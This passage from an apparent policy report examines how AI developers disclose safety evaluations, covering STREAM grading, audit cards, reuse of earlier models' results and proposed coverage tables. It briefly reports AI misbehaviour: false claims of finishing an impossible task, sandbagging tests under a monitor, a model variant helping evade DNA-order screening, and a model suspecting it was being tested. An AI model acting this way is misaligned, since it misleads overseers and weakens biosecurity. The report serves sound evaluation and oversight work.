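They counted 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because they treated alternatives such as human and automated grading as a single criterion. For 16 of the 23, some report gave at least the minimum information on one or more tests, and for eight of those a report earned full credit. No report met the other seven, which include giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full, and saying what would have changed the verdict.

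The figure of 16 overstates how well the reports did, because it takes the best grade from any test. Scores on individual tests were much lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. If OpenAI had left out the long-form questions, only its better result would have remained and its report would have looked more transparent.

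Sometimes all three reports included a test but left out different details. Each company used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues looked up the expert scores for six of Gemini's tests. Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the other three, which readers could not have learned from Google's report.

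A coverage table would miss a problem in the o3 report. OpenAI ran the virology test in a format with a single correct choice, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model has to find every correct choice, and when it tested the two models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI named the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so this was hardly concealment. But a coverage table would list the test only as "run", and readers would not learn that the easier format had hidden an improvement. To see this, they would need the kind of detail that STREAM requires about each test.

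Reed and colleagues' selection of reports also shows a gap in the standard. They needed reports with enough information to grade, so the least transparent companies, which had published nothing about their flagship models or too little to compare, received no grades. The study did not consider uplift studies, which STREAM doesn't cover. Anthropic's Claude 4 report describes a controlled trial of whether the model helps people acquire and plan bioweapons, but this did not affect the company's grade.

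Three reports from one spring are a small sample. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time, and Anthropic's September 2026 report, which makes at least nine admissions, fits that impression. The exercise would have to be repeated on current reports to find out whether the seven unmet criteria are still unmet.

### Was there enough time and money to finish?

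STREAM requires developers to say how long their teams had to consider the results before release, but not whether they finished testing. The checklist in *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) requires evaluators to state whether their resources were sufficient "to conduct all planned evaluation activities", and which constraints limited the scope or depth of their work. This is the most direct requirement about unfinished plans in any of these standards.

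Heron 2's developer would have to answer no. A conscientious developer would probably also say which tests it had failed to finish, but Staufer and colleagues describe the checklist as a flexible guide, and a one-word answer would technically be enough.

An audit card describes the context of an evaluation, either in a separate document or in a section of a model report. It states who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators must also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Unlike STREAM, the format applies to red teaming and uplift studies as well as benchmarks.

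Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports on leading AI systems, written by developers and outside evaluators and published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on each item. The average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), but averaged only 0.35 on access and resources, because 13 of the 20 had nothing on the subject. As in STREAM, an explained gap counts as good reporting, so a report that disclosed having no review process and justified this would get full marks for that item.

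Governments and companies rarely asked for this information either. Only two of the 21 laws, guidelines and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined required or recommended that evaluators report their access and resources. Reporting this information may also be difficult in practice. One of their interviewees, who builds evaluations at an AI company, said that resources, including time, are often hard to measure in a chaotic situation. If so, some developers would struggle to say exactly how much less testing they did than planned.

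Other guidance gives readers indirect clues about missing evaluations. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) covers benchmarks and uplift studies. According to McCaslin and colleagues, its checklist includes stating a test's computing budget and recording the analysis plan in advance. A stated budget would help a reader judge whether a low score comes from a weak model or from a test that stopped too soon.

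*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scored 87 might not be better. If the evaluators had stopped after 25 questions with 21 correct, the usual calculation would give a range of about 65% to 94%. The wider range shows that the test was small, but not that the evaluators had planned a larger one. The interval also assumes that the questions are a fair sample, which would be false if the evaluators ran the easy ones first.

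The Canadian post is one of a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives more technical advice on designing, running and debugging tests, but it covers only automated evaluations, in which software or another model grades the answers, and not red teaming or uplift trials.

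### Tests that every model should have

A reader can spot a missing test without seeing the developer's plan if there is a standard list of tests for every model. In March 2025, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, proposed a short list of this kind in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They want each developer to report what its model can do without safeguards, how reliably it refuses dangerous requests with safeguards in place, and how easily attackers can get round those safeguards.

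Under that rule, a report with only some of these tests would have an obvious gap, as most reports did at the time. Bowen and colleagues found that Google had published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, while Anthropic had published them for Claude 3 and 3.5 only from a version that rarely refused. Meta publicly described its weapons testing of Llama 3.1 in a single vague sentence. OpenAI had reported both kinds of result for o1, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had reported neither.

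Bowen and colleagues also ran a small experiment to show why both kinds matter. They estimated what each model knew from its scores on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that models almost never refuse. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on the knowledge questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A report with only the knowledge scores would have made the two models look equally risky. With so few requests, the exact percentages don't mean much, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method.

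They also consider the objection that a developer needs only one convincing argument that its model is safe. On this view, there is little point in testing a model's refusals if it can't do anything dangerous. They reply that refusal tests also show whether the safeguards are likely to work on the next, more capable model. A coverage table could accommodate both views, because a developer that stopped after one argument could mark the refusal tests as dropped and give that argument as its reason.

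A fixed list works only for tests that someone thought of in advance and considers suitable for every model. Heron 2's monitoring test would not have been on such a list, because its developer designed it for a particular concern about loss of control.

*Evaluation Cards*, the 2026 project that proposes its own reporting format, has a public website that gathers results from leaderboards, testing software and community contributions, and shows what each model scored on each benchmark. The researchers, from the international EvalEval Coalition, collected results automatically because evaluators had rarely filled in earlier forms and checklists. When they wrote the paper in June 2026, the site held 101,843 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

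If a developer hasn't published a score, the *Evaluation Cards* website leaves the cell empty and never fills it with an estimate. Its principles include the line "Silence about a safety benchmark is itself information." That is partly true, but it is hard to say what the information is. The site covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and has results for 49,865 of the roughly 3.7 million possible pairs, or about 1.4%. Most of the blanks have ordinary explanations, such as nobody seeing a reason to run that benchmark on a small model. A few may be for tests that a developer ran and preferred not to publish, but nobody can tell which from the grid.

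The coalition's audit of the filled cells found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for. For 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6% of them. The results come through automatic converters and scraped leaderboards, so some details may have been lost, but the researchers attribute the gaps to the public record itself and think that any site using the same sources would show them.

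For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so if a developer leaves a bad score out of its report, there will usually be no other published score to reveal it. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, they disagreed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

The site has a field for a link to a preregistration, and the researchers found it empty for every benchmark. The lack of information about plans is partly deliberate. Their written framework covers test plans and changes to them, but they left most of these items off the site because they usually leave no published record, and asking evaluators to enter them by hand would again produce forms that nobody completes. A coverage table consists largely of such items, so the developer would have to fill it in, because software that collects published results could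 not.

*EvalCards* (2025), a different proposal with a similar name, would have reports link each claimed capability to a specific benchmark and each score to the prompting set-up that produced it. Readers could then see when a developer had claimed a capability without a test to support it, but the links would not help them find tests for which the developer had made no claim.

### Details withheld on purpose

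Most of the standards let developers keep dangerous details out of public reports but differ on what they require in return. Under STREAM, a developer loses no points for omitting sensitive details if the report includes an attestation from an independent party. Bowen and colleagues want the company to give its full methods and results to a government body such as an AI safety institute, which would write a public summary for the model report. At a minimum, they want companies to say publicly whether a model crossed each capability threshold, even if the exact scores stay private.

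Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with safety-critical content, methods for getting past safeguards, and test questions that could end up in the training data of later models. It suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, trusted bodies and developers. Evaluators who hold back a dataset should still describe how they made and checked it. The guidance has no equivalent of the attestation, so readers wouldn't know whether any trusted body had seen the data. Staufer and colleagues' checklist includes a question about what the evaluators will redact, but it doesn't provide for outside confirmation either.

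An attestation can help only if the public report mentions the test, because otherwise readers have no reason to ask whether anyone independent has seen the results. In one of STREAM's model answers, an imaginary developer lists "unreported internal testing" as an important source of evidence for its conclusion and says that it assessed 12 threat scenarios whose details it can't publish. From this short statement, readers learn that the tests exist, roughly how many there were and what the developer concluded from them, without learning anything that would help an attacker. STREAM doesn't require such a statement for every unpublished test.

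### The standards side by side

The table compares five of these proposals on the questions a coverage table would answer. It leaves out the advice from RAND and the international network, which is mostly about how to run a test well.

| Standard | Planned tests listed? | Partial runs marked? | Model version named? | Omissions explained? | Withheld details attested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | No | Yes for a subset of questions; no for fewer attempts | Yes, with an estimate of the difference if it is an earlier version | Only within tests that the report includes | Yes |
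| Staufer and colleagues (audit cards) | No, but evaluators say whether they could carry out all their plans | In general terms, as limits on scope or depth | Yes | Evaluators say which parts of the system they excluded | No, but evaluators say what they redact |
| Bowen and colleagues | No, but every report should include the same basic tests | No | Results with and without safeguards | No | Yes, through a government body's public summary |
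| Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | No | No | Yes, with settings | No, only the limitations of tests that were run | No |
| *Evaluation Cards* | No; the field for a preregistration link is empty throughout | In the written framework, as departures from the plan | Yes, matched to a standard list of names | No; the site shows blanks without reasons | No |

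## When can a result from an earlier model stand in for a new one?

A developer that reuses an old result is predicting that a new test would come out about the same. This prediction is often good, and repeating a long trial with human volunteers for every small update would be expensive and add very little information. But readers need a way to judge whether the prediction is sound or just convenient for the developer. The answer depends on what changed between the two models and what the test measured.

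### Reasons to reuse a result

Developers have three main reasons for using an earlier model's result in place of a new one. The two models may have the same weights and differ only in how they are run. The developer may have changed the model only slightly, say with a little extra training. Or the old score may have been so far below the level of concern that even a large improvement wouldn't reach it.

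The Frontier Model Forum describes a second comparison that can support a release, besides the one with a stronger model already judged safe. In this comparison, the new model is about as capable as a model that particular safeguards made safe, and the developer gives the new model similar safeguards.

Whether an earlier result can stand in for a new one depends heavily on which model is more capable. If Heron 1 couldn't help a novice plan laboratory work and Heron 2 is weaker, Heron 1's result is an upper bound on Heron 2's, and nobody needs to repeat the trial. If Heron 2 is stronger, the result is only a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out that Heron 2 could help.

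According to the Forum, the comparison also needs tests that track broader ability and still separate strong models from weak ones. The Forum warns that two models can score similarly on general tests even if one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk.

### OpenAI's Pro models

OpenAI sells Pro versions of its reasoning models to customers who will pay more and wait longer for better answers. The *GPT-5 system card* describes the Pro version as the ordinary "thinking" model in a setting that uses parallel computation. Apparently it makes several attempts at a problem at once and picks the best. The weights are the same, so this ought to be the easiest case for reusing the ordinary model's results.

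The argument over reusing earlier results began with o3-pro in June 2025, when OpenAI referred readers to its existing report on o3, saying the underlying model was the same. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that OpenAI calls these reports system cards because safety depends on more than the model. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would be similar, or because its staff had other launches to prepare, "they should just say that".

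In August 2025, OpenAI called its safety results for GPT-5's thinking model "strong proxies" for the Pro version and stated that it had not rerun those tests on Pro. It did test Pro on biology, because parallel computation can raise some scores and the thinking model was already near the "High" threshold. This is a sensible rule, since a modest boost matters much more when a model is just under a threshold than when it is far below.

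Outsiders found it harder to tell whether OpenAI had applied the same rule to later Pro models. GPT-5.2 Pro came out in December 2025 without its own report. Two researchers noticed this after they accidentally ran a biology benchmark on the Pro version instead of the ordinary one, which cost them $6,000. Pro did so well that they looked for OpenAI's safety results to compare, and found none. When GPT-5.4 Pro also came out without its own report in March 2026, the two researchers wrote the post described earlier, which accused OpenAI of releasing the world's best model without safety tests.

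The critics soon corrected part of the post. Other readers pointed out that Pro was probably the same model with extra machinery around it, that the practice went back to o3-pro, and that people had complained before. The critics conceded that "system" might be a better word than "model". They still recommended that outsiders test such releases quickly, partly because OpenAI itself had thought GPT-5 Pro worth testing on biology.

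One reader defended OpenAI by pointing out that any customer can put the same question to the ordinary model many times and have a model choose the best answer. If the ordinary version is safe under that use, Pro adds little danger. This is mostly convincing, but it assumes that the tests on the ordinary version included that much effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls its evaluations a lower bound and warns that longer runs or different scaffolding (the software around a model) could bring out more capability, and Pro is roughly that kind of scaffolding.

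OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) again treats most results as strong proxies for Pro, but OpenAI says it tests Pro separately where the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. On a set of biochemistry tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. Switching to Pro raised the score about five times as much as moving from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5 did. On questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80%, while Pro scored slightly above it, at 81.67%.

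OpenAI reasonably skipped its hacking challenges for Pro because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them. The omission is harder to judge for the simulated network attacks, where GPT-5.5 completed 14 of 15 scenarios and OpenAI lists no result for Pro. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-5.5 before release, found that scores on its own cyber tasks were still rising when the model reached its limit of 50 million or 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). More computation was still helping, so Pro might well have done better. However, when OpenAI tested for the most severe cyber abilities using a great deal of computation, GPT-5.5 produced no working critical exploit.

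OpenAI's handling of Pro had clearly improved by April 2026. The company disclosed that it had tested Pro on some evaluations and skipped others, and sometimes gave the reason. But these statements appear under individual tests, and for many tests OpenAI gives only the general sentence about proxies.

### Abilities carry over better than behaviour

A model that can explain a laboratory technique will rarely lose that knowledge in the next version. Its behavior, such as whether it refuses a request or reports honestly on its work, can change much faster.

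GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and its biochemistry score was little more than one percentage point higher. But when the research group Apollo Research gave both models a programming task that was impossible to complete, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished it in 29% of samples, against 7% for GPT-5.4. A developer that reused GPT-5.4's results for GPT-5.5 would have had a nearly correct biochemistry score but would have understated the rate of false claims by a factor of four.

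Refusals can change just as abruptly. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes a model whose biological abilities had shifted only slightly from those of earlier models. One benchmark tests whether a model will help evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's outer filters off, earlier pre-release versions such as GPT-6 Astra had refused these requests, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every time. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so customers were probably never exposed. But a refusal score carried over from an earlier model would have hidden that one layer of protection, the model's own refusals, had nearly vanished.

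Models released on the same day can differ too. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol did not. Using Astra's results for Sol would have been cautious, but using Sol's results for Astra would have missed that Astra met the threshold.

Abilities don't always improve from one version to the next. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 Thinking 73% and GPT-5.5 93%. GPT-5.4 Thinking failed to evade a firewall, while the other two succeeded. If OpenAI had reused GPT-5.4 Thinking's result for GPT-5.5, it would have missed the newer model's ability to do this.

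### Rules for when to test again

Developers have tried to decide in advance how much a model can change before it needs a new assessment. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised a full assessment for any model "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. The trigger could be either a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. Anthropic measured the fine-tuning and elicitation gains in calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate their effect. The company has since revised the policy, so these thresholds may no longer apply.

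OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is triggered by events instead of dates. It covers new frontier models, agents that substantially advance the frontier, and smaller updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. It also covers changes in how OpenAI deploys a model that are large enough that the earlier capabilities report is no longer reasonably applicable. A Pro setting might be such a change, and OpenAI decides whether it is.

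A numerical trigger is easier for outsiders to check, and the GPT-5.5 report has one. OpenAI decided beforehand that a 30% jump in the biochemistry score between models would warrant further investigation. It measured the jump in percentage points (1.35 for GPT-5.5), so the score would have had to rise from about 31% to 61%, which makes the trigger very loose. If the trigger had been a 30% relative increase, a score of about 40.3% would have been enough, and Pro's 39.26% would have come close.

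This kind of trigger can also miss slow growth. If each new model scores 8 points higher than the last, no single release adds 30 points, but four releases add 32. Anthropic's 2024 rule avoided this problem by comparing each model with the last one the company had fully assessed, however many releases ago that was.

### How quickly does an old score go out of date?

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Most of the tasks involve software.

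Suppose a developer has decided that any model with a time horizon above 4 hours needs extra safeguards, and that its earlier model measured 2 hours. (The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so these numbers are only for easy arithmetic.) If the new model follows the trend, its expected time horizon is

2 hours × 2^(months between the models ÷ 3.6).

After one month the multiplier is about 1.2 and the estimate is 2.4 hours, still well under the 4-hour limit. After six months the multiplier is about 3.2 and the estimate is 6.3 hours, so the old result is no longer reassuring. The old score goes out of date when the estimate reaches the limit, which takes 3.6 months here because 4 hours is one doubling from 2. An old score of half an hour would be three doublings from the limit and would last nearly 11 months, so a score far below the level of concern can be reused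 for longer.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at about 131 days for models since 2023 (165 days with an older set of tasks) and 196 days for the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

| Doubling time | Estimate after one month | Estimate after six months | Months until the estimate reaches 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2.4 hours | 6.3 hours | 3.6 |
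| 131 days | 2.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 4.3 |
| 165 days | 2.3 hours | 4.3 hours | 5.4 |
| 196 days | 2.2 hours | 3.8 hours | 6.4 |

At the slowest rate, the six-month-old result is still just under the limit. The one-month-old result holds up at every rate.

The starting figure of 2 hours is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for doubt about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. At the top of that range, the old model in the example would have a time horizon of 2.9 hours, and its result would last only about a month and a half. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people could shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the old model might already have been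 over the limit.

Equal multipliers don't always mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that nearly all tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The step from 2 hours to 4 lies outside this flat stretch, so the example is fairly safe. A developer that reused a 3-minute result because it was ten times below a 30-minute limit would have much less margin than the tenfold gap suggests.

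The example's weakest assumption is that the new model follows the trend. The trend describes the best models across the industry, and two related models from one company can differ by much more or much less. METR estimated a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have given an estimate of about 8 hours for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's Pro models are a more extreme case, because they come out at the same time as the ordinary versions and some of their scores are still much higher.

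The trend may also be a poor guide to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He calculates that at an 80% success rate the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, old results about practical tasks remain usable for longer than the table suggests.

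If a plausible trend would put a six-month-old score over the limit by now, the developer should test again or explain why the trend doesn't apply to its model. An estimate below the limit is weaker evidence that the old result still holds, because it doesn't account for what the developer changed.

### How chemical regulators handle the same problem

Companies that make or import chemicals in the European Union face a similar choice. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires them to submit safety data, and some of the tests are slow and expensive and use many animals. But the law lets them predict a substance's properties from data on a similar one, which is called read-across.

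The company has to document why the data on the tested substance predict the effects of the untested one, because a similar structure is not enough by itself. The borrowed results must be good enough for classifying the chemical or assessing its risk, and must cover the main things the missing test would have measured. Where the length of exposure matters, the borrowed study must have lasted about as long as the missing test would have, or longer. The European Chemicals Agency reviews justifications and can reject them, and the company may then have to do the test.

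Most of this would transfer easily to AI. Shared weights are a kind of structural similarity, and running a quick benchmark on both models can help show that they behave alike. The rule about exposure is perhaps the most useful. For AI, it would mean that an old test can replace a new one only if the testers put in at least as much effort, in attempts, tools and computing power, as the new model's users could. Results from an ordinary model tested with a modest computing budget would not meet that standard for a Pro version.

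The comparison with chemicals is limited because a chemical's structure stays the same, while a developer may update a model several times a year. A justification for reusing an earlier model's result therefore needs an end date, or at least a list of changes that would cancel it.

### What a carried-over row must state

In the opening example, the only reason Heron 2's developer gave for reusing the Heron 1 novice trial was that the two models had similar exam scores. The table shows a fuller entry, with invented details.

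| What the developer states | Entry for Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| The model, checkpoint and settings in the old test, and its date | Heron 1, release version, safeguards off, five months before Heron 2's release |
| What has changed since | More training; Heron 2 can also search scientific papers |
| The old result and the level of concern | Novices with Heron 1 completed 12% more steps than those without it; concern starts at 30% |
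| A test that both models took | Exam questions: 81% for Heron 1, 82% for Heron 2 |
| How that test relates to the old result | It covers knowledge of viruses but not planning |
| Whether the old test used as much effort as users of the new model could | No; the novices' model had no search tool |
| What would trigger a new test | A rise of 5 points on the exam, a new tool, or six months |

By its own rule, the developer should have run the trial again, because it has added a search tool, which is on its list of triggers. This is so even though the old result was well below the level of concern and the exam scores hardly changed, both of which favour reusing the result.

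## What would a complete coverage table contain?

The Heron 2 table at the start had four columns, which is enough to show the idea. To check a developer's claims, a reader would also need to know which version the developer tested, how much of the work it finished, and whether the result mattered to the release. A complete table needs twelve columns. Here is the full entry for Heron 2's hacking test, with more invented details.

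| Column | What the developer writes | Heron 2's hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | The class of harm | Cyber |
| Evaluation | The test's name and a short description | 40 hacking exercises on a practice network |
| Claim it informs | The statement about risk that the test could support or undermine | Heron 2 can't break into a well-defended company network by itself |
| Version planned for | Checkpoint and safeguards | Release checkpoint, safeguards off |
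| Version tested | The same details for the model that took the test | Release checkpoint, safeguards off |
| Planned amount | Tasks, attempts, tools and hours | 40 exercises, 10 attempts each |
| Amount done | The same units | 25 exercises, 10 attempts each |
| Status | One of the four | Partly run |
| Reason | An entry from a short fixed list, with details | Out of time: the network failed in the last week, and the other 15 exercises will follow within a month |
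| Effect on the release decision | What result would have changed the decision | Success on any of the five hardest exercises would have delayed release |
| Who ran it | Team or outside organisation | The developer's security team |
| Link to results | Scores, or a statement of why they are private | Section 4.2 of the model report |

If the five hardest exercises were among the 15 that never ran, the test left out the part that could have delayed the release. Readers could not have known this from the original four-column row.

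Six of these entries belong to the plan: the domain, evaluation, claim, planned version, planned amount and decisive result.

The claim column is there because developers use the same test for different purposes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company no longer uses Monorepo-Bench, a software engineering benchmark, to judge whether its models could speed up AI research, because the benchmark was becoming saturated. But OpenAI did use it to test whether Astra can deliberately underperform without a monitor noticing. Each pairing of a test with a claim therefore needs its own row, so that the table can list Monorepo-Bench as dropped for the first claim and run for the second.

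The version columns have to cover safeguards as well as the checkpoint. All the GPT-6.2 Astra variants that SecureBio tested before release had the same checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026, sent preliminary findings on October 30, and received updated configurations on November 6, eleven days before the release. If the table named only the checkpoint, one model would appear to have contradictory results, because an early variant rarely refused screening-evasion requests and its replacement always refused them.

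The effect column separates tests that inform a decision from tests that a developer runs out of curiosity. OpenAI partly does this in its GPT-6.2 report, which lists the evaluations behind each risk domain's rating under one heading and "Additional informational assessments" under another. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If OpenAI had dropped Bio-Probe, it would have lost some useful information, but probably no rating would have changed.

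### Choosing a status

Three questions, taken in order, settle the status of almost any row:

1. Did the test produce at least one score that the developer still stands by? If not, the row is *dropped*.
2. Did the score come from the checkpoint that the developer is releasing? If not, the row is *run on an earlier model*, and it needs the extra details described in the previous section.
3. Did the developer finish the whole planned amount? If not, the row is *partly run*. If so, it is *run*.

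An evaluation with any shortfall is listed as partly run, even if it completed 399 of 400 planned attempts. Otherwise each developer would pick its own cut-off. Readers can see from the amount columns that one missing attempt hardly matters.

If a developer ran part of a test on the released checkpoint and the rest on an older one, the table should list the two parts in separate rows. A helpful-only version of the released checkpoint counts as the released model if the plan called for it. OpenAI ran three new biological design tests on both the released Astra and a helpful-only version and used the better score. This is a sensible precaution because the helpful-only version isn't always stronger. In a test on predicting how mutations affect the protein SHP2, the released version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35.

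A complete table also has a row, marked "dropped", for each test the developer has retired since its previous report. It includes a row for each danger that the developer's safety framework or threat model names but no test covers.

The label *cannot be determined* is only for outsiders trying to rebuild the table from a published report. A developer knows whether it ran a test, so its own table needs only the four statuses.

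### Hard cases

**The model refuses to answer.** The developer still asked the question, so the row is still *run*, but the amount-done cell should show how many questions the model refused. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons, with a threshold of 80%. Astra's raw score was 63.33%, or 38 correct answers. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as successes, the score rose to 90%, or 54 answers, so about 16 questions got no proper answer. A third method, leaving out those 16, gives 38 out of 44, or 86%.

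Astra is therefore below the threshold on one method and above it on the other two. OpenAI relied on the 90%, the cautious choice. On OpenAI's three other tests of practical biology skills, the adjustment did not change which side of the threshold Astra was on. A developer should always publish the score with refusals counted as successes, since that is the highest score the model could have achieved on the questions it was asked.

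**The grader is broken.** If the developer repairs the grader and scores the test properly, the row stays *run* and the repair is noted in the reason column. OpenAI did this with SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 security flaws in the software that runs web pages' code. It found that the public grader was not accurate enough at deciding whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it added a second AI agent to audit each solution and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. If nobody can repair the grader, the row is *dropped*, even though the model took the test. If the fault affects only some tasks, the row is *partly run*.

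Whether a flawed test can still count as *run* also depends on which way the flaw pushed the score. OpenAI tested whether models can pick the one protein out of five that binds to a target, and found that some interim checkpoints had worked out from a label in the test software that there was only one right answer. That clue could only have made the test easier, and Astra still scored 0.0% against a threshold of 30%, so the flaw doesn't undermine the reassuring result and the row can stay *run*. But the 0.0% is odd, because picking one protein at random from each set should be right about a fifth of the time. Something other than ignorance may have held the score down.

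A coverage table would need a dated list of changes, like the one at the front of the Astra report, because some errors are found only after publication. On September 22, nearly three weeks after the release, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health benchmarks because it had configured the tests wrongly.

The UK AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, ran out of time to complete its multi-step tests of Astra's monitorability, which is how easily a monitor can catch the model misbehaving. The row should be marked *partly run* if any of these tests produced a score and *dropped* if none did. OpenAI's summary doesn't make clear whether any did. The institute should choose the status itself, because the developer has an interest in the answer and may not know how much the evaluators had planned.

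A short deadline can also weaken a completed test. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra, with fast access for only two of them. It warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the time was short and partly because Astra often suspected it was being tested. The days of access belong in the amount columns, next to the number of runs.

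A row for a shortened test is *run* if the short version was always the plan, and *partly run* if the full version was planned but replaced when time got short. For example, OpenAI used a "Lite" version of PostTrainBench, which measures how well a model can improve another model by further training. The Lite version allows five hours instead of ten and covers only 12 combinations of starting model and target benchmark. OpenAI had introduced the suite with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so *run* is very probably right, but only a dated plan could prove it.

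### A short list of reasons

If developers could write any reason they liked, many would write only "not a priority". Other fields have dealt with the same problem, and three of their formats are worth borrowing from.

The Global Reporting Initiative's standards for sustainability reports let a company omit a required item for only four reasons: the requirement doesn't apply, the law forbids disclosure, the information is confidential, or the information is unavailable or incomplete. The company must explain the reason it gives. A company that lacks the information must also describe what it is doing to get it and how long that will take.

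ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, requires a Statement of Applicability, in which an organisation lists the security controls it needs, justifies including each one, and states whether it is in place. The organisation must also justify leaving out any control on the standard's reference list, which has 93 entries in the 2022 edition. The statement therefore records whether a control is needed separately from whether it is in place, just as a coverage table separates planned evaluations from completed ones.

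The closest match to a complete coverage table comes from medical research, where reviewers have to decide what a missing trial result means. The Outcome Reporting Bias In Trials (ORBIT) classification has nine categories for results that a trial report omits or gives only in part. They separate cases where the reviewer can see that the researchers measured an outcome from cases where the reviewer has to guess. A newer tool, ROB-ME, uses a grid with studies down the side and outcomes across the top. Reviewers mark whether each missing result was probably left out because the researchers disliked it, is missing for an unrelated reason, or is missing for a reason they can't determine.

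The first two formats suggest a closed list of reasons with required details. The medical tools suggest also asking, for every row not marked *run*, whether anyone had seen results from that test on this model when the developer decided to stop. The list below has six reasons.

| Reason | What the developer must add | Example from the Astra report |
|---|---|---|
| Another result made it unnecessary | That result, and the rule that made it decisive | None |
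| Saturated | The latest score, and the test that now does the job | Two older hacking tests |
| Replaced | The new test, and what it covers that the old one didn't | VulnLMP, another hacking test |
| Invalid | The fault, and whether it raised or lowered scores | OPQA, which had some unsolvable problems |
| Out of time, staff or access | What is left to do, and a date for finishing it | The UK institute's multi-step tests |
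| Forbidden by law | The law | None |

Confidentiality is not on the list of reasons for skipping a test because it is only a reason to withhold the score. It belongs in the results column, preferably with an attestation.

OpenAI says it was working to replace two of its biological tests before it began testing Astra, so Astra's scores can't have been the original reason for replacing them. It doesn't say whether it had also planned to retire the three hacking tests before then.

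### The table for GPT-6 Astra

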